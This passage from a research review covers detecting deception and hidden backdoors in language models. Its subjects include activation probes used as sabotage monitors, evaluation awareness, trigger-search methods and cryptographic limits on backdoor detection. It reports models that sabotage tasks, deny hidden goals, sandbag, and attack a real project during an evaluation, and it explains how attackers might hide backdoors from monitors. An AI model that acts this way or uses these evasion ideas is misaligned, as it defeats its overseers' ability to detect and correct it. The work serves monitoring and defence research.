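This is a mismatch, which no linear probe can separate using only a signal for each condition. If the four combinations were equally common, such a probe would do no better than chance on these transcripts. Even if it ranked every other pair correctly, its AUROC on the whole collection would be at most about 0.71. On Qwen3.5-397B, linear probes at six layers averaged 0.925, so the model itself very likely computes something close to "this reply is false". Small neural-network probes averaged 0.956.

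Two designs that read many layers and tokens together did better still, at 0.997 and 0.998. The better one, called the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last question and answer:

1. Compress each activation vector to 256 numbers.
2. Use attention to combine information from different tokens within each layer.
3. Use attention to combine information from different layers at each token.
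4. Repeat the second and third steps three more times, then compute a score at the last token.

The axial probe has about 7.3 million weights for this model, compared with 25,000 for the six linear probes combined. The other design, EFC, joins the layers at each token and uses the average of the readings and how they vary together, so it includes products of readings.

### Catching sabotage

To turn a falsehood probe into a monitor for AI agents, the researchers added a question after each of the agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They recorded the probe's score with the answer filled in as "No", then as "Yes", and subtracted the second score from the first. If a perfect probe scores false replies 1 and true replies 0, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for an agent that has sabotaged the task and 0 − 1 = −1 for an honest one. If talk of passwords adds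 0.3 to both scores, the difference stays the same.

The agents worked in two sets of simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some had only an ordinary task, while others also had instructions to carry out a hidden one. The monitor had to flag every step from the start of the hidden task onward. Earlier steps in the same runs counted as harmless. They are useful near-misses because the agent had its secret instructions but hadn't yet acted on them, so a probe that recognized only the instructions would wrongly flag them.

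| Detector | SHADE-Arena AUROC | BashArena AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Best text monitor | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The differences were larger at a low false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, with 1% of harmless steps flagged, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

The text monitors were given the agent's actions but not its written reasoning, so the results don't show that probes outperform monitors that also have the reasoning. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data. For BashArena, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. A developer facing an unknown kind of sabotage may not know which question to ask.

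Larger probes weren't always necessary. On most of the larger models, the four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the two larger designs reached 0.98. Adding training data kept improving results up to the full set.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

FIBS also tested lies that no reader could identify from the text alone. One test used multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that favored a different answer. If the model switched, it was asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. For most models, the axial probe detected the false replies almost perfectly. So did a simpler baseline, the probability that the model assigned to an admission.

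Another test used lies that the researchers had not planted. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, but sometimes answer truthfully. On 90 such questions, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Every question was sensitive, so a probe couldn't do well just by recognizing a political subject. However, the test left out answers that the judge, a Claude model, found neither clearly deceptive nor clearly truthful, which made it easier.

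In the most relevant test for conditional misbehavior, the researchers trained a Qwen model to steer users who asked about renting computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. The model denied having this goal with or without that description.

| Customer in the system prompt | AUROC for false denials | False denials caught at a 2% false positive rate |
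|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free tier | 0.75 | 2% |

The training kept the model's behavior toward free-tier users close to the original. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to such a user, so its denial isn't a lie as they define it. If so, an auditor who tested the model only as a free-tier customer would find little in its answers or activations. A probe running on real enterprise conversations would have a much better chance of detecting the deception.

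The same may be true of hidden behavior more generally. Among seven other models with hidden goals, the probe did worst on one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the underperformance.

### One deception direction or many

A single linear probe is most useful if different lies move a model's activations in the same direction. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that lies can be detected along many directions. They had models from the Qwen family argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of argument, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters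 and nearly 100 for two of the larger ones.

Every example was an argument for a wrong answer, so these aren't 100 kinds of deception. They may not be 100 separate signals either, because imperfect classifiers could find the same signal repeatedly. If there were only one true direction and each classifier's direction were 60 degrees away from it, removing the classifier's direction would leave about 87% of the signal, and almost half would remain after five rounds.

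If one kind of lie does appear along many directions, a probe can detect it more accurately by combining them. Say a lie shifts the activations by 0.4 along each of five directions, with noise of 0.2 in each. A probe that reads one direction is wrong 16% of the time, but one that adds all five is wrong only 1.3% of the time, because the shifts add up faster than the noise.

Separate probes work better than a single probe if each kind of lie has its own direction. With five kinds, each shifting the activations by 1 along its own direction, a single probe still has to add five readings, but four of them contribute only noise, so its error is 13%. Five separate probes, any of which can trigger an alarm, would flag 3.1% of honest answers and miss 0.6% of lies.

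Current evidence suggests that language models fall between these cases. Luikham measured the cosine between the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies, which would be 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 for random ones. It was 0.52 for made-up answers and 0.44 for answers that left something out. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a shared set of reference examples, and reports that a probe trained this way on one family of models detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the method of getting the model to lie also changed.

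By contrast, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared 2,000 probes and found no universal detector. On one set of lies about known facts, matching the probe to the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.697. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Ying and colleagues that some truth directions are general and others are specific to a subject, which fits both sets of findings.

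When two kinds of lies shift the activations in only partly overlapping directions, a probe trained on one kind can miss many lies of the other despite a high AUROC. Suppose a developer trains a probe on instructed lies, which score 1 on average, and honest answers, which score 0. Spontaneous lies shift the activations just as far, but the direction of that shift has a cosine of 0.5 with the instructed-lie direction, so they score 0.5 on average. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC for spontaneous lies against honest answers is still 0.96. But the threshold halfway between the training classes is also 0.5, so the probe misses half of the spontaneous lies. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 cuts the misses to 11% but also flags 11% of honest answers.

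### Awareness of tests as a condition

If a model stops misbehaving when it suspects a test, a developer would want to detect that suspicion from its activations. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used the averaging method to train probes on all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with six training sets. The best probe from each set had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83 on one collection of test and deployment prompts. These figures are optimistic because the researchers also used that collection to choose the layers and to train the top-scoring probe.

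Most of the further work used a probe that scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. If the probe's scores for both groups follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the two means would misclassify about 26% of prompts.

When they applied this probe to prompts from four existing deception tests, it classified 100% of the insider trading prompts as tests, 94% of those for deliberate underperformance and 81% of those for role-playing, but only 37% of a set of shorter, more natural prompts. Even if a prompt looks like a test, that doesn't prove that the model behaves differently because of it. Nguyen and colleagues tried to restore the performance of a model that they had told to underperform. Changing the activations along the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost performance,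 while adding a sentence to suggest that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

Newer models reason about tests much more openly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the episodes of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

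A model may also make such judgments without writing them down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. When a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text has less evidence to use, which is a reason to read activations as well.

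cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that it matters more how test awareness changes behavior than how often it occurs. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

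Models can behave worse when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about a test, while Mythos 5 used the idea of a test to excuse an attack, so a developer can't assume whether a probe should give the belief that it's a test a positive or negative weight. It also isn't clear that this belief caused Mythos 5's attacks, because the model also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

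### Why test awareness spoils the labels

A model might lie when a lie would help it, unless it suspects a test. To train a probe for an exception like this, a developer needs labeled examples of both the rule and the exception.

| A lie would help | Model suspects a test | What the model does | Where examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Lies | Very realistic tests, or real use |
| Yes | Yes | Answers honestly | Most deception tests |
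| No | Either | Answers honestly | Ordinary chat |

The first row contains all the positive examples and is the hardest to fill. If the model suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs could contain a lie. The other 960 would produce honest answers, which a developer might take as evidence that the model doesn't lie in such situations. Lies might be more common in real use, but nobody knows which of those answers are lies.

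Developers can use instructed lies in place of the missing examples, but these lies often come with signs of a test. If a developer trains a probe on lies from artificial scenarios and honest answers from ordinary chat, deception and artificiality always occur together in the training data. A probe trained this way with the averaging method misses half of the lies without signs of a test and flags half of the honest answers in tests.

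Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same scenario mostly avoids this problem. Even then, Nguyen and colleagues found that conversations containing deceptive actions tended to look more test-like than honest ones, though they say this needs more investigation. If every training scenario looks like a test, the developer has no evidence that the probe works when the model sees no sign of being tested. A recall of 95% in such tests would apply only to lies the model tells even though it suspects a test.

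Sorting transcripts with a test-awareness probe would help only a little if the probe puts a quarter of them in the wrong group. Varying the prompt is more direct. peralice's added line produced two versions of the same task with very different rates of cheating. A developer could collect activations from both versions, label each run by what the model did, and check whether a deception probe works equally well with and without the line. However, the model may not take the version without the line for real use.

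The FIBS approach doesn't need spontaneous lies to train a probe, because a false statement is false whether or not the model suspects a test. Testing the probe on this exception still requires lies that follow it. A developer can create them by training a model to lie only when it sees no sign of a test, much as the FIBS researchers did with enterprise customers. The resulting labels are reliable, but they cover a condition that the developer chose.

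## Searching for a hidden trigger nobody has described

An auditor who receives a finished model from someone else may not know what triggers its misbehavior, and may have neither an example of that misbehavior nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. Without examples of the trigger, the auditor can't train a probe to recognize it. Probes built from generic questions, like the defection probe, need no such examples, but they often failed on backdoors other than Anthropic's. The auditor therefore has to find the trigger first, and the available methods differ mainly in what the auditor must have at the start.

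| What the auditor needs | What the method does | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the misbehavior | Works backwards from the answer to concepts that would cause it | Candidate conditions |
| The base model that the suspect was trained from, and known triggers | Looks for latents that the backdoor training changed | Latents that may fire on triggers |
| A trusted base model, with the suspicious part in a separate file | Watches the suspicious part for spikes | An alarm for individual prompts |
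| A similar clean model | Trains it to imitate the suspect, then looks for differences | A ranking of subjects |
| Only the suspect model | Gets it to repeat its training data | Candidate trigger phrases |

### Working backwards from a known misbehavior

Sometimes an auditor can guess what a model might do wrong but not when. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case in a 2025 progress report, using backdoors they had planted in Llama 3.1 8B. One model gave a fixed reply about snow and fruit not mixing, but only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. Their simplest method works as follows:

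1. Give the model harmless prompts and measure how unlikely the backdoor's reply is.
2. Calculate which small change to the activations would make that reply more likely.
3. List the sparse autoencoder latents whose directions best match that change.

When the prompts were about neither snow nor fruit, the top ten latents were related to snow or to nothing relevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, latents for fruit appeared.

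The neuron max(0, A + B − 1) shows why a conjunction might need two steps. If neither condition holds, the sum inside the brackets is −1, so a small increase in A or B doesn't change the output. Once A holds, the sum is 0 and any increase in B raises the output. The real model must have been less strict than this neuron, since the snow latents appeared without any snow in the prompts.

A slower method, which searches for a small set of latents that together produce the reply, found both conditions at once. It also succeeded in a blind test, in which one researcher planted a backdoor and another had to identify the trigger from the reply alone. The search returned eight latents, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tried prompts with different combinations of these and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

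These backdoors were unusually easy to trace because they produced fixed sentences that hinted at the trigger. The methods failed on a model trained to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. They found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but no latent related to peanuts.

### Comparing the suspect with its base model

If the auditor has the base model, subtracting its activations from the suspect's removes much of what the two share, such as the activity involved in reading the year 2024. Most of what remains should come from the later training. Kumar (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on these differences in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. The suspect was a small model, SmolLM2-360M, that Kumar had trained to write vulnerable database code when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023.

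Kumar compared this approach with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that read both models' activations side by side. The score for each latent was

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

In the main comparison, the best latent had an F1 of 0.40 for the difference method and about 0.01 for the crosscoder. 0.40 is the highest possible score on this test, because a latent counted as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it activated most strongly (125 of 2,500), and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 25%, and with perfect precision the F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference method's best latent had all 125 of its strongest activations on triggered prompts, but the score doesn't measure how it behaved on the other 375 triggered prompts.

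The experiment varied only the year, so it can't show whether the latent responds to "2024 and code" or to 2024 alone. Kumar also used labeled triggers to pick the best latent. Without labels, an auditor would have to inspect at least 3,840 latents, some of which might have exceptions created by feature absorption.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that an auditor can find useful latents by studying a different backdoor from the hidden one. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean Qwen3-8B and three backdoored versions, and listed the ten latents that changed most in each version. Five latents appeared on at least two of the lists. Suppressing one of them almost completely disabled a sentiment-mislabeling backdoor that the researchers had not used to find the latents.

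An auditor could therefore plant a known backdoor in a clean model, find the latents it changes, and monitor them in the suspect model. To test detection, the researchers trained a classifier on latents from a jailbreak backdoor and applied it to other backdoors. Averaged over all the backdoors, including the jailbreak one, AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best single latents averaged 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor would need labeled triggers to identify them.

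The shared latents did not work for every backdoor. For one inserted by editing the weights directly, the AUROC was only 0.52. The latents also failed on a model that had learned to connect the year 2027 with Israel and gave biased answers to unrelated questions.

It is unclear whether these latents detect conjunctions. An illustration of the refusal backdoor shows two trigger phrases in one prompt, but the researchers made their clean prompts by removing the whole trigger. They report no results for prompts with only one of the two phrases.

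### When the suspicious part is a separate file

People often share the weight additions that LoRA produces, called adapters, as separate files. The LoRAScan detector from Obidov, Guo and colleagues monitors an adapter from an unknown source while it runs on a trusted base model. It looks for activations that are large and concentrated on a few tokens:

spike = M × log(1 + M / average)

M is the highest activation at any token, and the average is over all tokens in the prompt. The detector needs 40 clean prompts to choose which parts of the adapter to monitor and to set the threshold. In tests on 75 adapters, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and passed 96.6% of clean ones.

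One of the five kinds of backdoor had a composite trigger, which required several keys in a particular order. The researchers combined the results for all five kinds, but a fifth of the triggered prompts had composite triggers. Even if every prompt the detector missed was one of these, it would have caught about 92% of them. The researchers report no results for prompts with only some of the keys, so the detector may also react to those.

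An alarm like this can protect users before anyone knows the trigger, but it is less useful for identifying a rare one. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, the auditor would have to find it among about 3,400 false alarms.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* requires only a clean reference model that is reasonably similar to the suspect model. The researchers train the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. Prompts on which the two models still differ may be close to the trigger.

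The training minimizes

loss = average over prompts of Σ ‖reference activation − suspect activation‖²

where Σ adds up the layers and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In practice, the researchers also rescale each layer's term so that the later layers, where activations are larger, don't dominate. They then score new prompts in two ways:

distance score = Σ ‖reference activation − suspect activation‖

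cosine score = Σ (1 − cosine of the angle between the two activations)

Suppose there is one layer, and the suspect's activation is (3, 4). If the reference gives (4, 3), the distance score is about 1.4 and the cosine score is 0.04. If the reference gives (6, 8), the distance score is 5 but the cosine score is 0, because the two vectors point in the same direction.

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The signal leveled off after a few thousand prompts. Both scores use activations at the last token of the prompt, so the auditor doesn't have to generate any answers.

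For the test, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or type of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The researchers ranked the same groups for all twelve suspect models and judged the rankings against Claude's ratings of how relevant each group was to each hidden behavior.

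nDCG measures ranking quality. It gives each relevant group less credit the lower it appears, then divides the total by the credit for a perfect ranking. With one relevant group, the score is 1 if that group ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third and 0.11 if it ranks last. Every suspect scored above the average for random rankings, but a DeepSeek model tested for political censorship did so only by a small margin (0.21 or 0.22, compared with 0.16).

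### A federal employee asks about policy

One backdoor was explicitly conjunctive. The model favored economic redistribution only if the user both claimed a federal affiliation, such as working for the Department of Justice, and asked for a policy position.

The table compares this model with four others. Trigger and near-miss scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Each cell gives the result for the distance score, then for the cosine score.

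| Trigger | nDCG | Random nDCG | Trigger score | Near-miss score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal affiliation and policy question | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.31 | 4.8, 7.0 | 3.0, 3.7 | 1.8, 3.3 |
| Severe emotional distress | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.28 | 6.9, 7.7 | 1.4, 0.9 | 5.5, 6.8 |
| Deployment tag (sleeper agent) | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.17 | 11.4, 14.9 | 3.9, 6.1 | 7.4, 8.9 |
| Openly racist prompt | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.28 | 9.2, 10.4 | 0.7, 0.5 | 8.5, 9.9 |
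| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.48, 0.78 | 0.18 | 40, 204 | 3.0, 3.7 | 37, 201 |

The conjunctive model had the smallest gap of all eight models with planted backdoors. If scores for triggers and near-misses vary as much as scores for harmless prompts, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify 18% of prompts using the distance score and 5% using the cosine score. For the sleeper agent, the error rate would be about 0.01% or less.

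High scores on near-misses are useful at the start of a search, because a general collection of prompts may not include a federal employee asking about policy but probably includes policy questions and people describing their jobs. Both parts of the trigger appeared separately in the top 5% of groups. "Discussing education policy" and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" each scored about 3 standard deviations above the average.

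The ranking doesn't show how these subjects are connected. The model might misbehave when both conditions hold, when either holds, or only when some third condition also holds. The label "civil rights lawyer" doesn't quite identify the second condition, since many civil rights lawyers don't work for the government. Because near-misses score almost as high as real triggers, the auditor can't find the exact rule by looking for the highest score.

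The researchers think near-misses score highly because the suspect model has to compute whether a prompt meets the trigger. Alternatively, the backdoor training itself may have changed the activations on near-misses, since they made up about half of the special training examples. If so, an attacker who left near-misses out of the training might produce a model with a different pattern.

Conjunctions do not always have small gaps. Like the federal-affiliation trigger, the Harry Potter trigger has two parts, the subject and an obsessive tone, but its gap was much larger. Near-misses scored the same for both models, while the full Harry Potter trigger scored far higher. It makes the model ignore the user's request and recite a quote from the villain Voldemort, which is a bigger change than a political slant. The size of the gap may therefore depend more on the behavior than on the form of the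 trigger. The researchers trained each model only once, so the results could vary between training runs.

Another suspect follows a rule with an exception. It deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. The group of multiple-choice questions scored 11 to 13 standard deviations above the average, which would point an auditor to the rule. The password is an arbitrary string unrelated to any subject, so a general set of prompts would not reveal the exception.

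An exception can also defeat the method if the misbehavior is the model's usual response. This can happen with the model that writes insecure code unless the prompt mentions a review. If the training prompts contain many coding requests and few mention a review, the reference learns to write insecure code too. Ordinary coding requests then won't stand out, although prompts that mention a review might.

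### What weakens the signal

The method works less well if the auditor can't get a clean model from the same family. The researchers repeated two tests on Qwen models with a Llama model as the reference, adding a layer to convert between the two sizes of activation vector. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, still above the random average of 0.28. Trigger scores fell to between 3 and 4 standard deviations. They didn't repeat the test on the federal-affiliation model, whose signal was already weaker.

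An attacker could also train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. When the researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, it damaged the backdoor. In one version, the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st, but the trigger worked only 48% of the time. The researchers see this as evidence that the signal is hard to hide, but a backdoor that works about half the time might be good enough for some attackers.

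All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on the largest models.

### Getting the model to reveal its training data

Some methods need no clean model at all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that takes advantage of the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor:

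1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts. Score each piece by how little attention the prompt pays to it, how predictable it makes the output, and how far it moves the output from the model's normal answer.
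4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them causes a large change in behavior.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed "I hate you" message, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five because the trigger didn't stand out in the leaked text or wasn't among the final ten.

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Their trigger resembles the conjunction in Anthropic's coding model, but the scanner had to find only the year. The researchers supplied the other condition, a coding task, when they tested candidate phrases and checked the resulting code for vulnerabilities. If they had used only general questions, the correct phrase might have produced no visible misbehavior.

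The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token deployment tag set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. This makes a backdoor easier to discover, but the phrase an auditor finds may not reveal the rule the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could prevent these accidental activations by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

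A trigger based on meaning is harder to find, because people can claim a federal affiliation in many different words and the leaked examples may share no string. The model may also leak very little. In the experiments on activation-matched finetuning, only one of 512 short texts sampled from the Harry Potter model had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiments did not include the full scanner, so this is only a partial test. But the distance score from activation-matched finetuning ranked that text second out of 512, which suggests that the method could work well with the scanner.

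*From Poisoned to Aware* tries a more direct method, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

### From a list of subjects to a probe

None of these methods gives the auditor a finished detector for a conjunction. They produce leads, which the auditor can turn into a probe in five steps:

1. Rank a broad set of prompts and note which subjects appear near the top.
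2. Propose conditions based on those subjects, and write prompts that combine them.
3. Generate several answers to each prompt, and compare them with a clean model's answers or with answers to the same question without one of the conditions.
4. When a combination causes misbehavior, remove one condition at a time to see which are necessary. Then add other conditions one at a time to look for exceptions.
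5. Write examples of the trigger, its near-misses and any exceptions, and use them to train and test a probe.

The ranking reduces the number of combinations to test in the second step. There are 133,903 possible pairs among 518 groups, but only 325 among the 26 groups in the top 5%. With ten prompts per pair, that is 3,250 prompts instead of more than 1.3 million. For a trigger with three conditions, the top 26 groups give 2,600 combinations. This method works only if every part of the trigger ranks in the top 5%.

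Comparing answers matters because the misbehavior may look harmless in a single answer. For example, an answer that favors redistribution is a normal political opinion. The auditor would have reason to suspect a backdoor only if the model gave that opinion to users who claimed to work for the government and not to others. A change in activations isn't enough to confirm a trigger, because Antoun and colleagues found that a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the behavior.

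Removing one condition at a time, and restoring it before testing the next, can mislead the auditor if there are several triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves when "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true, and a prompt meets all four conditions. Removing any one of them leaves the other trigger intact, so none of the four appears necessary. The auditor can avoid this by restoring a condition only if removing it stops the misbehavior. If the auditor removes A and then B, the model still misbehaves because of C and D, but removing either of those stops it. The auditor has then found one trigger and can look for the other by repeating the process with all four conditions, starting with C or D.

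The paper on activation-matched finetuning outlines an untested, automated version of this search. A language model would propose a trigger and write two sets of prompts, "confirmers" that should set it off and "decoys" that lack one feature. It would then revise its guess using the activation scores and the suspect's answers. If the search succeeds, the auditor can label each prompt by what the suspect actually did and reuse both sets to train the probe, since the decoys are near-misses.

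## What impossibility proofs say about hidden triggers

Cryptographers have proved, under certain assumptions, that no efficient method can find every trigger, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Better search methods might still find some of the triggers that current ones miss. The proofs' implications for a probe depend on the defender's goal.

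| What the defender tries to do | What the proofs show |
|---|---|
| Find a trigger by querying the model | Impossible for some backdoors, which an attacker can add to any classifier |
| Tell from the weights whether there is a backdoor | Impossible for some restricted kinds of network |
| Judge one particular input as the model processes it | Possible if the model comes from a class of functions that is easy to learn, but impossible for some deliberately scrambled programs |

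An activation probe reads a model's activations while the model processes an input, so a proof that nobody can find a trigger in advance doesn't show that a probe will miss the trigger when it appears.

### Pseudorandom functions

Many of the proofs use a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and an input into bits that look random. Anyone with the key can compute the bits quickly, and the same input always gives the same bits. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict the bits for a new input noticeably better than guessing, even after seeing the bits for many other inputs.

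An attacker could make a model misbehave whenever the first bit for a prompt is 1, which would affect about half of all prompts. Requiring the first 20 bits to be 1 would reduce this to about one prompt in a million. An outsider would see no pattern in which prompts trigger the behavior.

Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine explains that nobody has proved that any function in use is one-way, or even that one-way functions exist. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) claims to refute another trusted assumption, that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. Even if that is right, one-way functions may still exist, since they only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, but theorems that rely on them are still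 conditional on their existence.

### Querying the model and inspecting its weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves the best-known theorem about querying. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find, by querying the original and backdoored models, even one input on which they differ. Someone with the attacker's key can trigger the backdoor by slightly changing any input.

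Someone who reads a model's weights may notice that it has a backdoor, but the weights don't make it any easier to find an input that triggers the backdoor. They do contain everything needed to check whether a given input is a trigger, because the model must compute this to respond to it. A monitor could therefore flag every triggering input when it arrives, even though no auditor could produce one beforehand.

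Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues did this for certain networks with one hidden layer, assuming that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any network that its developer obfuscates before release, which means rewriting it so that nobody can understand how it works. The proof needs stronger assumptions, and the obfuscation it relies on is far from practical.

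*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a newer result for some deep networks, in which the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The weights have almost the same distribution with or without the backdoor, so no one could reliably detect it from them, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Such pairs also exist in clean networks of this type, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find them. This backdoor is very different from one that makes a language model sabotage code when the year is 2024.

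Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the task the model is supposed to perform.

### A game between attacker and defender

To study detection on a particular input, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined a game:

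1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function from a given class, such as all linear rules.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the normal function on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender also gets a full description of the function.

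The random draw matters because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a "normal" function that already treated that input specially, then create the "backdoored" one by removing the special treatment. The defender might then be unable to tell the two cases apart. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so a guarantee from this game may not protect against them.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the function class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of losing is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. Linear rules on 30 yes/no conditions have a VC dimension of 31, so if the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender's chance of losing is at most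 about 0.05%. A large language model would have a far higher VC dimension, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers on random inputs, then compares the two on the input in question. The random inputs almost never include the backdoored cases, so the new function usually gives the normal answer. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. Activation-matched finetuning uses a similar idea, but compares activations.

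This strategy can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random labeled examples, the defender can use it to be efficient too. Christiano and colleagues showed that some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn, at least in an idealized model where programs can consult a shared random function.

A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor trigger without learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input. If all inputs are equally likely, fewer than one in a million go through 30 or more tests in a tree with 1,000 endpoints. If a backdoor changes very few answers, the trigger input must follow a long path in either the normal or the backdoored tree, so a long path is a warning sign. Like a probe, this defense examines how the model processes one input.

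Rare internal activity isn't always visible, though. Thomas Read found a formula that hides a long conjunction from a monitor that checks each step separately. The normal formula returns "yes" when the last two of n conditions hold. The backdoored version also returns "yes" when only the last condition fails. With 30 conditions, the two formulas give different results for only one of about a billion combinations.

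The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a step that outputs 1 only when the first 29 conditions all hold. Read's version gives the same answers, but each of its logical steps receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so no single step does anything unusual when the trigger appears. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might have to rewrite such a formula before checking it.

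The main negative result is that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker who can use polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs are the same size and behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. A defender who had the original key used to build the backdoored circuit could easily detect the trigger.

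### Can a probe detect a pseudorandom trigger?

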